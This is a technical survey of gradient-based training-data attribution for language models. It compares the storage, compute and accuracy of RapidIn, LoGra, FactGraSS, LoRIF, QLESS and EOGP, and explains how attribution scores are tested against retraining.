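Pan and colleagues ran RapidIn on an RTX 8000, an older GPU with 48 GB of memory. For 57,000 examples and 100 queries, RapidIn took 6.3 hours with Qwen2-0.5B, 12.5 hours with Llama-3.2-1B and 22.7 hours with Gemma-2-2B. That is about 12 hours per billion parameters, going by the sizes in the models' names.

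Compression may account for much of this time. By default, RapidIn shuffles each gradient 20 times, and each shuffle reads and writes the whole gradient at least once. For a model with 8 billion parameters in half precision, the shuffles move 640 GB through GPU memory per example, which takes an A100 about 0.32 seconds. The forward and backward pass on 512 tokens takes about 0.16 seconds at the speed LoGra reached. At these rates, RapidIn would need about 260 GPU hours for the billion tokens that LoGra logs in 59 GPU hours. This calculation assumes a GPU with enough memory.

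With LoRA, the gradient is about 190 times shorter and the shuffling time becomes negligible (calculated). *DMin* (2024) compresses and caches gradients of image-generating diffusion models. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, computing and caching them took around 24 GPU hours with LoRA and 330 with the full model.

Pan and colleagues also provide the only comparison of RapidIn's and LoGra's resource use on the same machine, and LoGra appears to do much worse.

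| Data and model | Method | GPU memory | Disk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 instructions, Qwen2-0.5B | LoGra | 27.6 GB | 159 GB | 118.7 h |
| | RapidIn | 9.5 GB | 7.5 GB | 6.3 h |
| WikiText-2, Llama-3.2-1B | LoGra | 18.1 GB | 21 GB | 38.5 h |
| | RapidIn | 19.5 GB | 1.9 GB | 1.3 h |

The disk figures match the formula's predictions, but LoGra's times seem too long to be explained by the method itself. Even if every instruction were 512 tokens long, the forward and backward passes for Qwen2-0.5B would take this GPU only about an hour at its peak speed in four-byte arithmetic (calculated). Most of the 118.7 hours must have been spent on something else. The program may have read the store separately for each of the 100 queries, a total of 15.9 TB, which would take 44 hours at 100 MB per second (calculated).

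LoGra ran out of memory with Llama-3.2-1B on the instruction data, but with the same model on WikiText-2 it needed only 18.1 GB, less than RapidIn. In tests by Choe and colleagues, it needed only 23 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the failure probably came from a setting such as the batch size or text length. Running a few hundred examples on one's own machine is a better way to choose between the two methods than relying on these times and out-of-memory errors.

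### The time to answer a batch of queries

Once the store exists, a batch of queries takes

query time = store size / reading speed + time for the dot products

The program also has to compute the query gradients, which takes seconds. The dot products between 256 queries and 1.95 million training examples take about 460 trillion multiplications, which an A100 can do in a few seconds at peak speed (calculated). Reading the gradients takes nearly all the time. When Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT2-small, loading gradients took 96% of the 211 seconds.

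The number of queries in a batch therefore hardly affects the total time. The table shows the time needed to score a billion tokens, calculated from speeds measured on Llama-3-8B.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 queries | 178 h | 1.36 h | 131-fold |
| 256 queries | about 11,300 h | 1.76 h | 6,500-fold |

LoGra takes only 30% longer to answer 256 queries than four, because all the queries share one reading of the store. EK-FAC could fit only four queries in GPU memory at a time, so it has to recompute every training gradient 64 times to answer 256. The 6,500-fold speedup that Choe and colleagues report therefore applies to large batches. Someone who investigates one strange output at a time will see a speedup closer to 131-fold and wait over an hour for each answer.

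A faster disk would shorten that wait, but a faster GPU would make almost no difference. Reading 3.5 TB in 1.36 hours works out at about 0.7 GB per second. Li and colleagues read their stores from fast solid-state disks at 1.8 to 2.9 GB per second. At those speeds, the wait would be 20 to 33 minutes (calculated).

Reading speed also determines how much gradients must be compressed before storing them saves time. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* rejects saving full gradients because loading them would take longer than recomputing them. At LoGra's logging speed for Llama-3-8B, an A100 processes an example in about 0.11 seconds. In that time, a disk reading 0.7 GB per second delivers roughly 80 MB. Full gradients of 16 GB would have to be compressed about 200-fold to load as fast as they can be recomputed, and LoGra compresses them about 8,700-fold (calculated).

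Lin and colleagues report that RapidIn estimates influence within minutes and is more than 6,326 times faster. Their abstract does not name the slower method, so this number should not be compared with LoGra's 6,500. LoGra's figures show that changing either the baseline or the number of queries per batch can change such a ratio by a factor of 50 or more.

### The same data in both stores

With default settings, the two methods need very different amounts of disk for the same data. The sizes below are calculated for Llama-3-8B with two bytes per number.

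| Data | RapidIn | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| 57,000 fine-tuning examples | 7.5 GB | 105 GB |
| 1 billion tokens, in 1.95 million sequences | 256 GB | 3.58 TB |

RapidIn's store is 14 times smaller than LoGra's because of the settings chosen. A RapidGrad of 917,504 numbers would use exactly as much disk space as LoGra's 224 small matrices, and a LoGra projection to 17 × 17 numbers per matrix would use about as much as a default RapidGrad (calculated). Stores of the same size can still differ in accuracy, and comparing the resources the two methods use is only fair when their stores rank training examples equally well.

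Besides saving money on disks, the smaller store can be kept in memory. At 256 GB, it fits in the main memory of a large server, and a 7.5 GB store fits on almost any GPU. A program can then load the store once and answer later queries without reading from disk, which removes the penalty for small batches.

### From one billion to 100 billion tokens

Everything in the cost model grows in proportion to the data. Choe and colleagues say that disk space, more than compute, limited them to a billion tokens, and that with 1 PB of storage they could readily have handled over 100 billion on the same GPUs (up to four A100s). Logging 100 billion tokens would take four A100s about two months (calculated), so "readily" seems optimistic.

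The next table scales up their measurements. It uses their 2024 prices for Amazon's cloud, about $4 an hour for an A100 and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. Llama 3's pretraining data contains 15 trillion tokens. Every figure except the first store size is calculated.

| Tokens | Store | GPU hours to log | Cost of logging | Storage per month | GPU hours for 256 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
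| 1 billion | 3.5 TB | 59 | $237 | $77 | 1.8 |
| 100 billion | 350 TB | 5,900 | $23,700 | $7,700 | 176 |
| 15 trillion | 52.5 PB | 887,000 | $3.5 million | $1.15 million | 26,400 |

At 100 billion tokens, one disk at the original speed would take a week to answer a batch. Answering it in an hour requires reading 97 GB per second, which takes about 40 solid-state disks at 2.5 GB per second each (calculated). At 15 trillion tokens, storage costs more than logging after about three months. A company could afford this, but it would probably log only a sample or use one of the methods that reduce storage further.

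### Storing or recomputing

Li and colleagues describe the total time after K batches of queries as P + KL, where P is the time for preparation and L the time per batch. They use this to compare two kinds of store, but it applies equally to the choice between storing and recomputing. A store has a high P and a low L, while recomputing has a high L. Storage adds a rent that grows with time:

cost of a store = GPU price × (P + KL) + storage price × size × time

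LoGra takes less GPU time than EK-FAC, as Choe and colleagues measured it, even for only four queries. Logging a billion tokens and scoring the four queries with LoGra takes 61 GPU hours in total, while EK-FAC needs 178 for the scoring alone (calculated).

That comparison favors the store too much, however, because EK-FAC can handle many more than four queries at once. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes a way to share each pass over the training data among hundreds of queries. The method multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature, then replaces each layer's part of the result with a rank-32 matrix, so the program needs to hold only two thin matrices per layer. This caused negligible error in the influence scores.

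For Llama-3-8B, a query compressed this way takes 168 MB instead of 16 GB, so 256 queries need 43 GB and fit on an A100 along with the model. The program can also multiply each token's input and output gradient by the thin matrices directly, without forming a full training gradient. If it used the GPU as efficiently as LoGra does, one pass over a billion tokens would take about 60 hours with 4 queries and 139 hours with 256, because each query adds more multiplications (calculated). No one has measured this program on Llama-3-8B, and these are the best times that recomputing could plausibly achieve.

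The table gives the number of batches at which a LoGra store becomes cheaper than recomputing, at the 2024 prices. The figures include the cost of logging, storage and scoring, but not EK-FAC's preparation.

| Way of recomputing | GPU hours per batch | Cost per batch | Batches needed if the store is kept for a month | Batches needed if it is kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC as measured, 4 queries | 178 | $712 | 1 | 2 |
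| Efficient shared pass, 4 queries | 60 | $242 | 2 | 5 |
| Efficient shared pass, 256 queries | 139 | $554 | 1 | 3 |

Even if recomputation is very efficient, a handful of query batches a year is enough to justify storing the gradients. The number of separate batches matters more than the number of queries. Recomputation takes only a few passes for a thousand queries that are ready on the same day, but ten passes for ten queries that arrive one by one over a year.

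Once a store exists, the question is whether to keep it. Deleting it saves rent but means another pass over the data when the next batch arrives. The longest gap worth paying for is

gap in hours = (GPU hours saved per batch × GPU price) / (terabytes × storage price)

For small batches, this is 59 × $4 / (3.5 × $0.03), or about three months. Cloud prices have changed since 2024 and differ between providers, but only the ratio of the GPU price to the storage price matters. Fast disks attached to the GPU server might cost four times as much per terabyte, which would reduce the gap to about three weeks. The amount of data cancels out, since both the GPU hours and the terabytes grow in proportion to it. Keeping the store is more worthwhile for a larger model, because the gradients take longer to recompute, while the store grows only with the number of matrices.

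For fine-tuning data, renting the GPU and disk space costs little. Logging 57,000 examples on a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA should take about an hour and a half on an A100 and cost about $6, and storing the RapidGrads costs 16 cents a month (calculated).

On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra did, with an LDS of 0.394 against 0.312. EK-FAC took 20 hours for a batch of 487 queries, while LoGra took 211 seconds after 37 minutes of preparation. For a few important queries, the extra accuracy may be worth the extra GPU time.

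Users who know all their queries in advance can instead estimate the curvature from a sample of the data, then project each training gradient with LoGra, score it against every query and discard it. This takes about the same 59 GPU hours as logging and needs almost no disk space, but any query added later requires another pass over the training data.

Further training makes a store out of date, so a team that updates its model every week should count only the batches it will run within that week. A store saves no GPU time over an efficient shared pass if the team runs one small batch per model version, but it cuts GPU time almost in half if the team runs two.

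## Reducing storage and speeding up queries after LoGra

For a billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra takes 59 GPU hours to log the gradients, 3.5 TB to store them and over an hour to read them for each batch of queries. Later methods reduce these requirements separately. FactGraSS compresses gradients faster, LoRIF stores fewer numbers per example, and QLESS and EOGP use fewer bits for each number.

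### Faster compression with GraSS and FactGraSS

LoGra multiplies every token's input and output gradient by dense matrices. Hu and colleagues replace these multiplications with masking and sparse projection, which require less compute.

Masking keeps some entries of a vector and drops the rest. A random mask keeps the same randomly chosen entries for every example and query. A selective mask is optimised to keep the entries that best reproduce the dot products between full gradients. The argument for dropping so many entries is that large networks have many redundant parameters.

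Sparse projection gives each gradient entry a random sign and adds it to one randomly chosen output number. RapidIn's random signs and group sums do nearly the same thing, but RapidIn needs repeated shuffles to form the groups. Sparse projection uses each entry only once, however many output numbers it keeps, and can skip entries that are zero. Per-example gradients contain many zeros in networks with ReLU activations, which turn every negative value into zero. Llama models use a smoother function that rarely gives exact zeros, so masking probably contributes more to the speed in those models.

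GraSS masks the full gradient and then applies the sparse projection. For linear layers, FactGraSS avoids building the full gradient:

1. Mask each token's input and output gradient separately, for example from 4,096 entries to 128.
2. Take the outer product of the two masked vectors and add up over the tokens, which gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers.
3. Compress these to 4,096 numbers with a sparse projection.

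Simply replacing LoGra's dense matrices with sparse ones does not work, because sparse projection is slow on short vectors. The table shows results on GPT2-small for two projection sizes.

| Method | LDS, 256 numbers per layer | LDS, 4,096 numbers per layer | Compression time, 4,096 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.234 | 22.2 s |
| Random mask only | 0.103 | 0.239 | 5.6 s |
| Sparse projection only | 0.124 | 0.239 | 136.5 s |
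| FactGraSS with random mask | 0.113 | 0.236 | 6.3 s |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hu and colleagues report that FactGraSS compresses gradients up to 165% faster than LoGra, though the gain is 165% to 175% based on their throughput figures (calculated). The whole logging pass is only about 17% faster, at 8,681 tokens per second compared with 7,367, because the forward and backward passes take as long as before. Compression accounts for about 27% of LoGra's logging time, so even instant compression would make logging only 38% faster. For a billion tokens, FactGraSS saves about 6 of 38 hours on an H200 (calculated).

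That 27% is surprisingly high, given that LoGra's projections add only about 1% to the arithmetic. The GPU probably spends most of that time moving data and starting many small operations. This would also explain why compression was almost as fast at 4,096 numbers per layer as at 256.

Masking loses any influence that depends on the dropped entries. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, keeping 128 of each leaves 0.1% of the weights. The same settings keep 2.8% of a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT2-small, so the good result at 4,096 numbers per layer is weak evidence about Llama. The test at 256 numbers per layer is closer to the Llama case, because FactGraSS then keeps 0.17% of the GPT2-small matrix (calculated). In that test, FactGraSS's LDS was 5% below LoGra's, and the random mask alone was 13% below. For Llama, Hu and colleagues show only an example chosen by hand from the top ten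 results, after filtering out outliers.

### Faster logging with the same scores

Better software can also speed up logging without a rougher approximation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a library that represents each layer's gradient either as a matrix or as the two vectors per token that produce it. The dot product of two gradients can be computed exactly from the vectors:

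g · g′ = Σₜ Σₛ (xₜ · x′ₛ)(δₜ · δ′ₛ)

Here x and δ are the inputs and output gradients, and the sums run over the tokens of each text. The number of operations grows with the square of the text length, so this method suits short texts and wide layers, while using the matrix suits long texts and large batches. The library estimates the operations each method needs for each layer and picks the one that needs fewer.

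With equal compression and batch sizes, it was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX on Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also ran on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200s. The comparison with LogIX used K-FAC and EK-FAC curvature, so LoGra's standard scores may not speed up as much. *Bergson* (2026) presents another open-source library, which stores gradients on disk for reuse and includes what it describes as the first public implementations of TrackStar and SOURCE.

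*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) records projected gradients during training, so a team that has not yet trained its model can avoid a separate logging pass. When fine-tuning Pythia-1B with LoRA, this added 2.6% to the training time, compared with 10.7% for LogIX used in the same way. For Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. The two methods had almost the same LDS on a small transformer. However, the parameters change during training, so the stored gradients do not all come from a single checkpoint.

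### Smaller stores with LoRIF

LoGra spends almost all of its query time loading gradients. A smaller projection would load faster but make LoGra much less accurate. When Li and colleagues cut the stored gradients for GPT2-small from 575 to 144 GiB, LoGra's LDS fell from 0.312 to 0.214, and at 36 GiB it was 0.137. LoRIF keeps a large projection but stores only an approximation of each projected gradient.

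For each layer, LoGra produces a matrix with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF approximates this matrix as a product uvᵀ, where u and v have only c columns each, so it stores c(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of d₁d₂. For one layer projected to 64 × 64, that is 128c numbers instead of 4,096 (calculated).

| Stored form | Numbers | Bytes in half precision | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 4,096 | 8,192 | none |
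| c = 4 | 512 | 1,024 | 8-fold |
| c = 1 | 128 | 256 | 32-fold |

Doubling both sides of the projection quadruples the size of LoGra's matrix but only doubles the size of the factors. With c = 1, the factors for a 256 × 256 projection contain 512 numbers, an eighth as many as LoGra stores for a 64 × 64 projection. Li and colleagues found that using extra disk space for a larger projection improves accuracy more than using it for a higher c.

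With c = 1, the dot product of two stored gradients is (u · u′)(v · v′). For the 2 × 2 matrix from the LoGra example, with rows (−3, 5) and (1, 1), the closest approximation with c = 1 has rows (−2.93, 5.04) and (−0.18, 0.31). This keeps 95% of the matrix's squared length but loses most of the smaller row (calculated).

Real gradients lose much more. A single token's gradient is one outer product, which c = 1 stores exactly, but a long text's gradient is the sum of hundreds of them. On GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, c = 1 kept an average of 30% to 39% of the gradient's squared length, depending on layer type. On Apertus-70B, it kept 55% to 74%. Li and colleagues do not attribute this difference to model size alone, because the models also differ in other ways.

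### Curvature for a large projection

Larger projections create a second problem, because the curvature matrix grows with the square of the number of values per layer. If LoRIF shrinks each side of GPT2-small's largest weight matrices only 4-fold, each projected gradient has 147,456 values, and the curvature matrix takes up 87 GB at four bytes per entry (calculated).

LoRIF instead finds the r directions with the highest curvature, using a *truncated singular value decomposition* of the stored gradients. It keeps these directions and treats the curvature everywhere else as zero, apart from the damping. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix plus one of low rank, then gives the score without building the large matrix. Rearranged, the formula is

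score = (1/λ) [ q · g − Σⱼ (σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + λ)) (vⱼ · q)(vⱼ · g) ]

where q and g are the projected gradients of the query and the training example, vⱼ is one of the r directions, σⱼ² is its curvature and λ is the damping. The score starts as a plain dot product and then subtracts most of the part that comes from high-curvature directions. With r = 4,096, the stored directions for GPT2-small's largest layers take up 2.4 GB each instead of 87 GB (calculated).

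In the toy model with nine copies of A and one of B, a truncated decomposition that keeps one direction, with damping of 1, gives A a score of 0.33 and B a score of 2. The exact damped scores are 0.33 and 1.82, so the error is small and B still ranks above A. A random projection to one number ranked A above B on average. The truncated decomposition does better because it keeps the gradient in low-curvature directions and omits only a small correction.

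Tests on GPT2-small confirm that the truncation lowers LDS only slightly. With a 16-fold reduction on each side, LDS was 0.214 for LoGra and 0.208 with 2,048 directions. The thin factors cause nearly all the loss. These results are for a 4-fold reduction on each side.

| Factors | Curvature directions kept | LDS | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 16,384 | 0.388 | 2,298 GiB |
| c = 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 | 511 GiB |
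| c = 16 | 16,384 | 0.306 | 256 GiB |
| Full matrix | 4,096 | 0.353 | 2,298 GiB |
| c = 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 | 17 GiB |

### How much LoRIF saves

On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues report that rank-1 factors cut LoGra's query time from 211 seconds to 11, and that truncating the curvature cut it further to 7. But accuracy was lower at the same projection size. With c = 1 and no truncation, LDS was 0.187, against 0.312 for LoGra. They also list 73 seconds for what appears to be the same configuration as the 11-second result, so it would be unwise to rely on the lower figure.

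Comparisons at similar or better accuracy are more useful. The score is LDS for GPT2-small and the tail-patch score for the other two models.

| Model | Method | Score | Store | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | LoGra | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| | LoRIF, c = 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| | LoGra, larger store | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| | LoRIF, c = 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
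| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| | LoRIF, same projection | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| | LoRIF | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF can either use a store 20 times smaller than LoGra's at a slightly lower score, or score 1.8 times higher with 60% less disk. Its advantage is much smaller for accurate scores on GPT2-small, where it saves only 11% of the disk, answers queries more slowly and needs 6 hours of preparation instead of 37 minutes. LoRIF seems to help most where LoGra has to compress very heavily, as on the two large models, where LoGra shrank each side of a weight matrix 128-fold and 512-fold.

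Part of the gain may come from damping. LoGra sets damping in proportion to the average of all eigenvalues of the curvature matrix, while Li and colleagues averaged only the r largest for LoRIF. When r is 256 out of 65,536 directions, LoRIF's damping could be up to 256 times as large (calculated). Their public code uses a third rule, half the average of all eigenvalues, so it may not reproduce the published scores.

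LoRIF still requires the gradient pass, and a larger projection makes preparation slightly longer. Preparing the larger OLMo-3-7B store took 72 hours instead of 68, but faster queries make up for the extra time after 47 batches of 1,000 queries. For the two Apertus-70B stores, this takes 25 and 295 batches. The disk space saving is immediate and will matter more to many users.

LoRIF also seemed to retrieve more relevant examples than LoGra. Li and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the top result for each of 1,000 queries on a scale of 1 to 5. On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGra 2.49, though more than half of the comparisons were ties. *Follow the Gradient*, from another team, adopts the compact format and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024, which corresponds to c = 1 and a 32 × 32 projection.

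### Fewer bits per number with QLESS

All the stores so far use at least 16 bits per number. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) tests how few bits are enough. It builds on LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by comparing LoRA gradients, randomly projected to 8,192 numbers per checkpoint. To store each number in b bits, QLESS divides it by the largest absolute value in the vector, multiplies by 2^(b−1) − 1 and rounds to a whole number. With one bit, it keeps only the sign.

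They used the scores to select 5% of about 270,000 examples, fine-tuned models on the selection and averaged the results on three benchmarks.

| Bits | Store | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.54 GB | 71.30% | 66.22% |
| 8 | 8.27 GB | 70.97% | 66.20% |
| 4 | 4.14 GB | 70.87% | 66.31% |
| 2 | 2.07 GB | 71.15% | 65.81% |
| 1 | 1.03 GB | 70.72% | 65.93% |
| Random 5% of the data | none | 70.35% | 64.71% |

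Averaged over five models, one-bit storage scored 61.3%, the same as eight-bit, while two-bit storage scored lowest, at 60.3%. This is probably because two-bit rounding turns every number smaller than half the largest one into zero. If the numbers are roughly normally distributed, that is about 95% of them (calculated). One-bit storage has no zero, so every coordinate still contributes. Dividing by the average absolute value instead of the largest raised the two-bit result on Llama-2-7B from 47.3% to 48.1%.

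This test is fairly insensitive to scoring errors. It selects about 13,500 examples at once, so errors in individual scores largely cancel out, and on Qwen2.5-7B even the 16-bit scores beat random selection by less than one percentage point. QLESS gives good evidence for using one-bit storage in data selection, but not for using it to find the ten examples responsible for one strange answer.

Loading Qwen2.5-7B's weights at four-bit precision reduced memory use from 35 to 26 GB and also left the benchmark average almost unchanged.

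### Choosing directions and storing signs with EOGP

Heo and colleagues combine one-bit storage with a better choice of what to store. Their method, EOGP, approximates the PCA that they proved to be the best choice when future queries are unknown. PCA on full gradients would be far too expensive, so EOGP works in stages for each weight matrix:

1. Estimate the curvature with EK-FAC, rescale the gradient by its inverse square root, and keep the directions with the highest curvature (262,144 of them for the OLMo 2 models).
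2. Run PCA on the results for a sample of training examples (10,000 for OLMo 2), and keep the main directions, for example 2,048.
3. Store the sign of each resulting number, plus their average absolute value.

The query goes through the first two steps but keeps its full precision. To score a training example, the method takes the query's dot product with the stored signs for each weight matrix, multiplies it by the stored average, and sums the results over all matrices. For very large stores, a variant called EOGP-R replaces PCA with a fast random projection.

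On GPT-2, EOGP at 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of influence functions that use K-FAC curvature and uncompressed gradients, which take 162 MB per example. Retraining without the examples that EOGP ranked highest also raised the model's perplexity more than retraining without those chosen by the other compression methods.

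The comparison may be unfair to LoRIF because Heo and colleagues reimplemented it with 256 curvature directions, whereas Li and colleagues used 1,024 to 16,384 on GPT2-small.

Retraining the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured how well each method reproduced the rankings from uncompressed EK-FAC. EOGP did clearly better than the others at equal storage. With less than 16 KB per example, it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much.

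EOGP is built on EK-FAC, so it has an advantage when EK-FAC is the reference. It still did better when Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same rescaling on the 7-billion-parameter model. On GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC also correlated with LDS across 28 configurations, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for the top 20 results. The more serious limit is that each query had only 1,000 candidate examples, while a real search may have millions.

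### Why signs work for EOGP but not for LoGra

One-bit storage can distort influence scores for some kinds of gradient store. Heo and colleagues compared scores on GPT-2 from one-bit and 16-bit stores with the same number of coordinates. The table gives the median correlation between the two sets of scores, by the size of the one-bit store.

| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
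| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, random | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| LoGra, PCA | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

For LoGra and GraSS, more coordinates made results worse. Heo and colleagues suggest that keeping only the signs works better for EOGP because its rescaling makes the coordinates more equal in size, so dropping their magnitudes loses less information. The order of operations probably matters too. LoGra multiplies by the inverse curvature after storage, which magnifies rounding errors in low-curvature directions, while EOGP applies the curvature correction to training gradients before rounding them.

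### What EOGP costs to prepare

These are the costs for 2,048 signs per weight matrix on one B200, a newer data-centre GPU.

| OLMo 2 model | Full gradient | EOGP per example | Fitting PCA | Logging an example with EOGP | Logging an example with LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 GB | 28.9 KB | 4.5 min | 0.056 s | 0.058 s |
| 7B | 13.0 GB | 57.8 KB | 8.9 min | 0.100 s | 0.132 s |
| 13B | 25.4 GB | 72.2 KB | 11.1 min | 0.147 s | 0.166 s |
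| 32B | 62.4 GB | 115.6 KB | 18.4 min | 0.247 s | 0.278 s |

The 18.4 minutes exclude the time needed to compute the EK-FAC statistics and the gradients of the PCA sample. At the speeds Choe and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B, computing EK-FAC statistics for 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each would take about four hours on an A100 (calculated). This is still a small part of the time needed to log a large data set.

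Disk space is a bigger drawback for small data sets. The PCA matrices take up about 1 GB for each weight matrix, or 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model, regardless of the number of examples. A store for 57,000 fine-tuning examples would take up only 6.6 GB, less than one-seventieth as much as the matrices. With the matrices included, EOGP needs less disk space than LoGra with about as many coordinates only when there are more than roughly 280,000 examples (calculated). Keeping 256 signs per weight matrix instead of 2,048 reduces the PCA matrices to 60 GB.

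The program also has to load these matrices for every batch of queries. Scoring 100 queries against only 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds on the 32-billion-parameter model. If someone runs one query at a time, that minute may be longer than the search itself.

### What could be added to RapidIn

RapidIn's vectors suit some of these steps better than others. None of the combinations below has published results, so the table describes what is mathematically possible.

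| Step | What it loses | Use with RapidIn |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, from GraSS | influence through the dropped entries | possible before the shuffle |
| Thin factors, from LoRIF | all but the strongest patterns in each layer | not possible after the shuffle |
| Truncated curvature, from LoRIF | small corrections in low-curvature directions | possible on a finished store |
| Quantisation, from QLESS and EOGP | differences in size between numbers | possible on a finished store |
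| EK-FAC and PCA directions, from EOGP | everything outside the chosen directions | would replace RapidIn's compression |

Quantisation is the most promising approach. Storing a RapidGrad as 65,536 signs and one average takes 8.2 KB instead of 131 KB, so the store for a billion tokens shrinks from 256 GB to 16 GB and fits on one GPU. If the numbers are roughly normally distributed, keeping only their signs raises the typical error by 25%. It also shrinks all dot products by about the same factor, which does not affect the ranking. Reducing the query to signs as well, as QLESS does, raises the error by 57% in total, so it is better to keep the query at full precision. A RapidGrad with 16 times as many one-bit numbers would take up the original 131 KB but have only about a third of the original error. All these figures are calculated.

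Anyone who plans to add a curvature matrix to the store later should keep more bits, given what happened to LoGra's scores. The truncated decomposition would reduce the matrix's size. For a RapidGrad of 65,536 numbers, storing 4,096 directions takes about 1.1 GB, compared with 17 GB for the full matrix (calculated).

Thin factors depend on the row and column structure of each layer's gradient, which the shuffle in RapidIn destroys. If RapidIn's 65,536 numbers were arranged as a 256 × 256 matrix, they would look like random noise. A rank-1 approximation would keep only about 1.6% of the matrix's squared length (calculated), compared with at least 30% for real layers in LoRIF.

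Masking would help mainly with full models, where shuffling may take longer than computing the gradient. Keeping a random tenth of the entries would cut the estimated shuffling time for 8 billion parameters from 0.32 to about 0.03 seconds per example (calculated). The sparse projection in GraSS could also replace the 20 shuffles with a single pass.

### Problems that a better store does not solve

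*Influcoder* does without stored gradients by training a small text encoder to reproduce a model's influence rankings. It processes examples 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute and needs less storage. Like ALinFiK, it can only be as good as the gradient scores it learns from.

Those scores can fail for reasons unrelated to compression. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and found that LoGra recovered less than 35% of the documents the model had learned them from. One cause is that the gradient of the usual loss on a token contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by using the loss −log(p/(1 − p)), and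 then count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

Changing the loss takes no extra disk space, but it has to happen before logging. Counting only the best tokens is harder, because LoGra, LoRIF and EOGP all sum over tokens before saving. For a text of 512 tokens and a 64 × 64 projection, storing each token's projected vectors separately would take 65,536 numbers per layer instead of 4,096 (calculated). Recomputing token scores for only a shortlist of documents would take less disk space, but it works only if the compressed scores put the right documents on the shortlist.

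## Testing the scores against retraining and planted data

An attribution program prints a ranked list of training examples even if its scores are wrong, so researchers use four tests to check these lists. The LDS and removal tests retrain the model on different data. The tail-patch score needs only one extra training step. Planted-data tests check whether a method finds examples that someone deliberately added.

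### Predicting the results of retraining

Computing the linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it. A higher sum predicts a lower loss.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over queries.

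Suppose four training examples have scores W = 4, X = 3, Y = 2 and Z = −1, and W and X are near-copies of each other. The losses below are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X | 7 | 1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| W, Y | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| X, Y | 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| W, Z | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| X, Z | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Y, Z | 1 | 6 | 2.7 | 6 |

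The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35) = 0.83. The error comes from adding the scores of W and X as if each gave the model new information.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the LDS unchanged, so it does not check their size. It is also a weak test of the top ten results, because each sum covers half the training set.

Randomness in training lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. If the outputs of two independent sets of retrained models correlate at 0.25, perfect predictions would correlate with either set at only about 0.5 (calculated). Li and colleagues therefore trained five GPT2-small models on each of 100 subsets and averaged their outputs for each subset.

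Fine-tuning a pretrained model can leave too little influence for an LDS to measure. When Nautival fine-tuned Pythia-160M to classify the sentiment of sentences, no method had an LDS above 0.07. The estimated ceiling was only 0.17, with a spread of 0.32, so the test could not separate good methods from bad ones. Nautival's explanation is that a pretrained model relies on features it already has and barely depends on any single fine-tuning example. LoGra's software reached 0.64 on a small transformer trained from scratch. An LDS is therefore meaningful only when compared with other methods' scores in the same experiment.

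### LoGra's results

Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on a simple network trained on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GPT-2 trained on WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They retrained models up to 1,800 times. They computed the LDS, and they also removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained with several random seeds and measured how much the output changed.

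LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain dot products, TRAK and representation similarity, which compares the model's hidden states. TRAK was not part of the WikiText test. The tests covered only methods that need nothing beyond the final checkpoint, so they do not show how LoGra compares with SOURCE.

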